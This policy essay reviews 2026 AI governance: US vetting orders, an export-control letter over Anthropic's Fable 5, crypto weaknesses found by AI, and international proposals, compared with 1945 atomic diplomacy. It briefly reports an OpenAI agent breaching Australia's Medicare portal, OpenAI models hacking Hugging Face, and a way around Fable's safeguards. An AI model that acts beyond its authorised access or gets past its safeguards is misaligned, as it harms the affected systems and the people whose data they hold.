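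President Trump began his term by rescinding a Biden order that asked developers to evaluate their models for safety. Fifteen months later, his staff were planning to vet new models themselves. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described Mythos as the first model to cause panic in Washington. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said that the White House was studying an order under which companies would release such models only once they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). PYMNTS, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, also reported that Mythos and other powerful systems had prompted the discussions. These accounts are stronger evidence that Mythos influenced the White House than the timing alone.

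The policy predated Mythos. The Commerce Department already had agreements with several companies to test their models before release. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) write in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that the planned order would have extended that arrangement, mostly by adding some coordination. Some of the order's tasks also resembled those in Biden's rescinded order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Mythos restored respectability to an approach that officials had recently thrown out. Hiroshima did something similar for the ideas that Bush and Conant had put to Stimson in 1944.

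The order nearly failed anyway. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May, but the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, until recently Trump's AI adviser, had called Trump that morning and reportedly passed on a fear in the industry that a voluntary review would turn into a licensing system and let China catch up. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead.

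He signed a version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. It directed the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies to run classified tests to decide which models were powerful enough to be covered. Developers of those models could then choose to give the government 30 days to examine them before other trusted partners got access. The leaked draft had allowed 90 days before public release. The order expressly ruled out any mandatory licence. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concluded that the administration felt it had to show some action but still had little desire to regulate.

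### The letter of 12 June

Ten days later the Commerce Department took the far more drastic step of sending Anthropic an export-control letter over Fable 5. Anthropic had just launched the model, which was in the same class as Mythos but had safeguards that, in the company's view, made it fit for general use. Somebody found a possible way around those safeguards. Officials sent the letter after failing to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*. Anthropic said that officials never told it why they wanted a pause. It also said that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a program and point out the flaws, which GPT-5.5 could do too.

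The letter required Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5, from foreign nationals anywhere, including in the United States. In response, Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis novel and uncertain. The department cited a regulation about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, then applied it to every foreigner without permanent residence. It was also unclear whether letting someone type questions to a model counts as exporting it. A Biden administration rule would have put the models themselves on the export-control list, but Trump's officials rescinded it in May 2025.

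So there was almost nothing ready to use for this step. A senior Commerce official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026). Frazier and Rozenshtein had predicted on 26 May that, without a settled process, the White House would respond to a threat with whatever it could "cook up in short order".

This letter is harder to trace back to April. The immediate cause seems to have been the flaw in Fable's safeguards, and officials would have worried less about it if Mythos had not already alarmed them. But the administration was also quarrelling with Anthropic. The Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk", and the two sides were in court. Rozenshtein thought the letter rested on disputed technical facts and personal conflicts.

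The department lifted the controls at the end of June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). By then the letter appeared to have affected other companies. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying that the government had asked it to, and it waited until July for approval of a wider launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the review is now voluntary in name only. The Center is a progressive think tank critical of Trump, but Sacks had feared the same outcome in May.

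The administration reportedly finished the details of the review in early August but has not published them. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center's article, lists some basic things outsiders still do not know, including whether a company in the scheme may share its model with a foreign government.

### The Medicare breach

In June, an OpenAI agent accidentally breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable", according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, published in the magazine Information Age in November 2026.

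Australia had a draft to return to, the ten mandatory rules for AI in high-risk settings that its government proposed in September 2024. The government dropped them in its National AI Plan of December 2025 and chose to rely on existing laws. The breach plainly made that decision look bad and, given the prime minister's anger, probably helped bring on the crackdown. But a government can plan a crackdown for months without passing a law, and Australia alone can do little about how an American company trains its agents.

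The Australian government most obviously lacked prompt warning. The Soviet Union stayed silent for two days after Chernobyl, but OpenAI's model had been inside an Australian system about three months before anyone told the Australians. California's law requires developers to report serious incidents to the state, which would not have helped Australia.

In the United States, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI had conceded it could have reacted sooner to stop its models hacking Hugging Face in July, and that some political leaders had renewed their calls for curbs. On 27 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that hospitals and water plants had only months to prepare for attacks using AI. Their open letter, described in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), called for "collective action", meaning better defences.

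The White House responded on 29 September, when Trump convened the heads of the industry and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page accord that he called "morally binding". The companies promised four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sees the accord as Washington's response to a run of safety failures, one that lets the companies police themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

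A few days later, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary. Trump had just ordered the federal government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI". His choice of an intelligence chief to run the group suggests that he sees AI mainly as a national security issue.

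### Weak cryptography, with a replacement ready

Anthropic had publicly looked for cryptographic weaknesses before. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described how Mythos Preview had weakened a proposed digital signature scheme and found a new attack on a cut-down version of a common cipher. Neither result affected any system in use, so the company's researchers could safely publish both.

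The discoveries made public in December concern cryptography in use. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had found the weaknesses separately in recent months and had promptly told the US government. The companies consulted officials about what to disclose and when. They have not named the algorithms or published their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

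The news was communicated poorly. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that on Wednesday 2 December the NSA told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption. The same day, the NSA and two other agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight large technology companies issued a statement backing the call for speed. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) cited specialists who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Cryptocurrencies fell sharply. By Saturday, *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported, an American official was assuring reporters that people did not need to hoard food. The companies issued their statement partly to end the confusion.

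In this case the cause is fairly clear, because the agencies cited the companies' disclosures as a reason for hurrying. But the switch to "post-quantum" cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers, had begun long before. American standards for it had existed since August 2024, and in June 2026 Trump had signed an order to speed up the switch, according to the *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*. The newer standards use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own switch to take several years and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

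This is the most encouraging of the three episodes and the least like 1945, because there is an adequate defence, as there was not against the bomb. A bank or a ministry can change its cipher without a treaty and without asking whether a rival will do the same. Secrecy is also easier to defend, since it only has to last until people have switched. Messages that someone has already intercepted and stored will remain vulnerable if they relied on one of the weak methods. The companies do not expect to be alone for long. They noted that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research, which is roughly what Franck's committee had said about Soviet physicists.

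### What governments have offered to sign

Three international proposals appeared in November. On the 9th, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*.

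The promise of alerts addresses the failure that Australia had just suffered, though there is no evidence that the Medicare breach led to its inclusion. It is also the kind of modest measure that governments adopted after Chernobyl. A small group can make it work to some extent, since OpenAI can warn a health ministry whether or not China has signed anything. Limits on training powerful models are harder for a small group to make work, because each company or country that stays out makes them less attractive to the rest.

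On 23 November, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing the risks of AI, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. The UN Atomic Energy Commission produced its first report within a year of its creation, but without Soviet support.

A week after Guterres, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction, and called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of it. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use the year to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, so there is no agreement to sign yet. A parliamentary committee asked for a British AI law in September, but Burnham has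 indicated that international principles should come first.

The United States and China both belong to the G20, so Burnham has chosen a better forum than the Paris Call if the aim is to bind the countries that matter most. But the G20 works by consensus, which gives each of them something close to the veto that Baruch and Gromyko argued about. Britain could end up with a text so general that everyone can accept it. Putting off domestic law until then would also mean that Britain goes into the talks with little experience of making such rules work.

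### Pacing, and the charge of capture

Some of the strongest demands have come from inside the industry. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for "deliberately" pacing AI development done by AI itself. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him.

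In November, Amodei outlined a possible American law in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Leading developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside tests and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. A developer with a much stronger new model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

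Axios reported in December that Sacks called this plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has shaped rules to its own advantage, for instance by making them so expensive to follow that small competitors give up. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic and OpenAI can afford resident evaluators much more easily than a new company can, and leading firms have less to fear from a slowdown.

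Still, a company can profit from a rule that also makes people safer, so we can't judge the rule by that charge alone. Some of Amodei's proposals would restrict the leading companies most, since only a company with a much stronger model would have to wait before using it. Anthropic was also the first company whose product the government blocked. As Rozenshtein notes, Amodei had argued that same month for letting the government block a dangerous model after an outside assessment, with protection against political favouritism. Anthropic then objected when the government blocked Fable without either. The company may want regulation only on its own terms, or it may want regulation done properly, and the episode is consistent with both.

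Alexandrov, the Soviet observer at Bikini, made much the same complaint about the Baruch Plan. He had a point, but that did not reduce the danger of atomic war. The same problem would arise abroad if Congress passed Amodei's law, because the law would not bind Chinese laboratories. The Chinese government could well see an American invitation to slow down as an attempt to preserve the American lead.

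### National control or shared control?

Parts of the demonstration that Franck's committee proposed have now happened with AI. In April, Anthropic showed that it had a dangerous model and kept it off the market, and a British government institute ran its own tests on the model. The institute had better access than the Soviet observers at Bikini, who could only watch from a ship.

The American government then moved the other way. Its letter of 12 June shut out foreigners, including those in allied countries, much as the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 shut out the British. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, describes the June order and the letter together as moving decisions about who may use these models out of open politics and into national security. Since then, the allies have mostly shared warnings. Later in June the Five Eyes, an intelligence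 partnership of five English-speaking countries, told businesses that they had months, not years, to prepare, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. The Record reported that in December American officials briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the cryptographic discovery was new and valid.

The alarms have also made the technology more attractive to the people they alarmed. Axios reported that by early May the White House was preparing guidance that would let agencies use new Anthropic models despite the Pentagon's blacklisting. On 5 June, three days after the executive order, Trump told the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff. He might well have done so without Mythos, since beating China was already his policy. But a model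 that can break into computers is both useful and frightening to a government, as the bomb was to Truman's advisers.

Eight months passed between the Mythos announcement and the joint statement on cryptography. By April 1946, eight months after Hiroshima, the UN Atomic Energy Commission existed and the State Department had published the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. No government has proposed a comparable body or plan for AI this year. Hiroshima was a far greater shock, but it also came at an unusual moment, so the comparison cannot show that the destruction of a city explains the difference.

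A simpler difference is that in 1946 the country with the bombs made the offer, though on terms that suited it. This year's offers have come from the UN, Britain and France, and company executives who cannot commit their governments. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in Britain, but its owner is American and did not join the Paris Call.
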